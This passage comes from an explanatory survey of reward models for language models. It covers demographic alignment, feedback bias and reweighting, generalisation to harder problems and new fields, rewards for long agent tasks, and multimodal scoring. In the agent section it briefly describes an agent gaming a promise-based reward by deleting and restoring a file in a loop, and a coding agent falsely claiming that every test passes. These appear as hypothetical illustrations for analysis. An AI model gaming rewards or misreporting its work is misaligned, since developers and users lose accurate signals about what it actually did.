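| United group | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.65 |

Elle found that overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model. On a second dataset, PRISM, which contains conversations between people and language models, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930. The ranking of the groups was more stable, with an average correlation between reward models of 0.67 across all groups in the Pew data. The correlation was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.05 for citizenship. The models aligned best with people from the American South and people with less formal education. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked low.

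In the example, the indifferent model appears to represent the divided group much better than the united one, even though it has no opinion. If the rewards in Elle's experiment were often close together, groups with widely spread answers would rank above groups with strong shared views for every model. This would explain the low rank of politically extreme groups as well as a learned bias would. A softmax over rewards also reflects how strongly the model prefers an answer, which needn't match the share of people who hold that opinion.

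The tests of stereotypes don't have this problem, because they depend only on which answer scores highest. In one dataset, the text often doesn't reveal who did something, in which case the correct answer is "unknown". The Beaver reward model never chose "unknown", while a small Pythia model tended to choose it whatever the question. UltraRM did well on this dataset, but on another it preferred stereotyped continuations for every demographic category. All the models did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups.

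Elle also tried to steer the models by adding a description of a person to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female." Three wordings had very small effects on alignment, and most models matched the target group better without the description. Most of these results date from the third quarter of 2024. A current generative model might follow such an instruction better, since it can apply criteria written in its prompt.

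### Replies to disagreement

Curation removes labelling errors, as the Skywork-Reward-V2 project showed, but it can also remove minority preferences. A filter that drops every pair whose label conflicts with an existing reward model discards labels that reflect unusual taste along with careless ones.

Scoring qualities such as brevity and detail separately keeps more information than a single score, because the weights can then vary between users, much as ArmoRM varies them between prompts. GPRL (Liu et al.) carries several preference dimensions into the policy update instead of first merging them into one reward. The developer still needs to learn each user's weights, and the policy needs some information about the user to write different emails for different people.

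User feedback is plentiful, but the people who leave ratings may not be typical. Suppose a product has 500 expert users, of whom 20% like a response, and 500 novices, of whom 80% like it. If 40% of the experts and 5% of the novices leave ratings, the developer sees 60 positive ratings out of 225, or 27%, although half of all users like the response. Propensity reweighting divides each rating by the probability that a user of that type leaves one. Each expert's rating then counts 2.5 times and each novice's 20 times, which recovers the true 50%.

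Liu and colleagues list CausalRM as combining this reweighting with a loss designed for noisy feedback. The reweighting needs good estimates of who responds. It also recovers only the average, which in this example hides that most experts dislike the response.

### New styles, harder questions and new fields

Even when everyone accepts the labels, a reward model will score text unlike its training data. Pan and colleagues point out that a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^50 sequences of only ten tokens, so almost all the text the model scores is new. Most new text resembles something in the training data, but the resemblance weakens as the policy changes.

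Liu and colleagues distinguish three kinds of unfamiliar input. The first is responses in a new style. Llama models tend to write a few structured steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions, so a reward model trained on one may misjudge the other. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Levine and colleagues in which a reward model was 72.3% accurate on familiar prompts and responses. Accuracy fell to 65.7% when random words replaced some words in the responses, and to 70.3% when the prompts were in another language. If guessing scores 50%, the model lost about 30% of its advantage over guessing on the altered responses and 9% on the translated prompts.

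Random replacement alters text more severely than a change of style does. Replacing a number in solution A could make the solution wrong, and then the original label would no longer be right. The 6.6-point drop shows that the reward model is sensitive to altered text, but it may therefore overstate the effect of switching from one fluent policy to another.

Harder questions are another source of error. Zheng and colleagues report separate ProcessBench scores on grade-school and olympiad problems for many process reward models.

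| Model | GSM8K problems | Olympiad problems | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 70.8 | 22.9 | 47.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.9 | 24.8 | 23.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 67.5 | 14.9 |
| RetrievalPRM-7B | 74.6 | 60.2 | 14.4 |
| ActPRM-X | 82.7 | 72.0 | 10.7 |
| o1-mini, prompted as a judge | 93.2 | 87.2 | 6.0 |

Each drop is partly due to the difficulty of the problems, since a subtle error in an olympiad proof is hard to find even for a judge that has seen many such proofs. The large differences between models suggest that training matters too. RetrievalPRM retrieves similar questions and steps and adds them to its input alongside the solution being scored. ActPRM collects new labels only where its predictions are uncertain, which concentrates the labelling on unfamiliar cases.

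A reward model trained on easy problems can help with hard ones. Liu and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues (not the Sun group that studied Bradley–Terry models) in which weighted voting with process models trained on easier problems beat majority voting on harder ones by 8 to 10%. A policy trained with PPO on rewards from such a model reached 34.0% accuracy, compared with 31.4% for supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset and 33.0% for the best earlier reinforcement learning result.

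These findings are compatible with the drops on ProcessBench. A scorer can miss many errors in hard solutions and still be more useful than counting votes, because it only has to favour right solutions somewhat more often than wrong ones. Hard problems also contain easy steps, so a model that has learned to reject "50 − 22 = 38" can reject the same slip in a long proof. The gain in reinforcement learning, however, is only one point over the earlier result.

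New subjects are the most serious problem, because knowing arithmetic doesn't help a scorer recognise a false claim about history. According to Liu and colleagues, VersaPRM found that a process model trained on mathematics transferred to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. The study then generated solutions in several fields, including law, philosophy and biology, and used a language model to label most of the steps. The data cost less than $100, and the resulting model did better across these fields.

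When a reward model is trained on legal data and then scores legal answers, the result is better described as wider coverage than as generalisation. Liu and colleagues likewise argue that data-based methods help mainly with the shifts developers anticipated when they built the dataset. They see more promise in generative models that write or accept criteria for each task. Even good criteria can't supply missing knowledge, so a judge told to check dates still needs the correct dates or a way to look them up.

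The surveys also disagree about which designs transfer best. Zheng and colleagues rate outcome models above process models, because "right" and "wrong" are meaningful labels in any field, while steps differ between fields. Pan and colleagues rate generative process models highly. Zheng and colleagues' argument is about how easily developers can make labels for a new field, and it doesn't show that an outcome model trained on mathematics will be accurate about law.

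### Tasks with hundreds of actions

An agent is a language model that takes actions with tools, such as opening a file, running a program or clicking a link, and reads the result before it acts again. A single task can take hundreds of actions, and neither of the usual kinds of score is easy to adapt to tasks this long.

A score for the final result gives very little information about the many actions in a long task. Suppose a software repair needs 200 correct actions and the agent gets each one right 97% of the time. If it can't undo a mistake, it completes the repair 0.2% of the time, and a group of eight attempts contains a success less than 2% of the time. In the other groups, all eight attempts fail and get the same reward, so these groups provide no training signal for GRPO.

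Scoring each action gives more feedback, but the text of an action often doesn't show whether it was good. Deleting a file may be a sensible repair or cause serious damage, depending on what else uses it. Opening the wrong file may still help by ruling out a possible cause. Liu and colleagues therefore want reward models for agents to evaluate how an action changes the state of the task, using evidence such as logs and tool output.

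Methods for labelling mathematical steps and combining their scores also scale badly to long tasks. For an attempt with 200 actions, Monte Carlo labelling with eight completions after each action, averaging 100 further actions per completion, would take about 160,000 actions. The software would also have to restore the files or web pages to their earlier state before each completion. Multiplying the step scores gives a long attempt a low score even when each action scores well, since 200 scores of 0.98 have a product of 0.018.

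AgentPRM scores actions by their promise and progress. According to Liu and colleagues, the scores reflect both an action's progress towards the goal and its relation to other actions. In the invented example below, promise is the chance of success after an action, and progress is the change in that chance. The agent starts with a 30% chance of repairing a program.

| Action | Promise | Progress |
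|---|---|---|
| Opens the file with the bug | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| Runs the tests | 0.55 | +0.05 |
| Deletes a file that the program needs | 0.10 | −0.45 |
| Restores the file | 0.55 | +0.45 |

These scores correspond to the value and progress of a mathematical step, and adding up promise as a reward would again encourage padding. An agent could gain 0.65 each time it deleted and restored the file, while the progress scores for the same loop add up to zero. Both scores still depend on a good estimate of the chance of success, which is harder to obtain when the outcome is hundreds of actions away. (Zheng and colleagues also describe a different system with nearly the same name, which trains an agent and a step-level critic together.)

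The August 2026 version of Liu and colleagues' survey lists several other ways to make feedback less sparse. HISR rewards sub-goals and uses hindsight to identify which segments mattered. ARBOR, built for search agents, keeps a store of reusable rubrics and adds process scores when outcome rewards provide no training signal. This covers groups in which all eight attempts fail, but the policy then learns from the rubric alone, so a poor rubric can do a lot of damage.

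A web agent's work is easy to score step by step, because each click or form entry is a separate action. Zheng and colleagues describe Web-Shepherd, a 2025 reward model for web navigation whose developers assembled about 40,000 pairs of better and worse steps. Liu and colleagues cite work in which reward models fine-tuned on agent data and used to guide search improved results on agent tasks outside the training set. Some transfer is therefore possible, although tasks that share the same kinds of tools are an easier test than a move from mathematics to history.

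A judge can also act as an agent. If a coding agent claims that every test passes, the judge can run the tests instead of assessing how convincing the claim sounds. This takes more time and compute than ordinary generative scoring, and the judge may make mistakes with its tools. An agent judge is most useful when an action leaves evidence that a program can inspect.

### Images and video

Reward models for images and video have to check text against the image or video. Suppose Ana's problem came as a photograph of a price list, and the policy misread $3 as $8. If all the arithmetic were correct, a scorer that reads only the solution would accept it. URSA, which Zheng and colleagues describe, prepares for such errors by inserting misinterpretations into its training examples as well as locating errors in reasoning.

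Zhong and colleagues found that preference data also cost more to collect for these media than for text alone. Liu and colleagues found that published multimodal reward models didn't take noticeably more GPU-hours to train than text models of similar size, but the reported figures often leave out the work of preparing and labelling the images and video.
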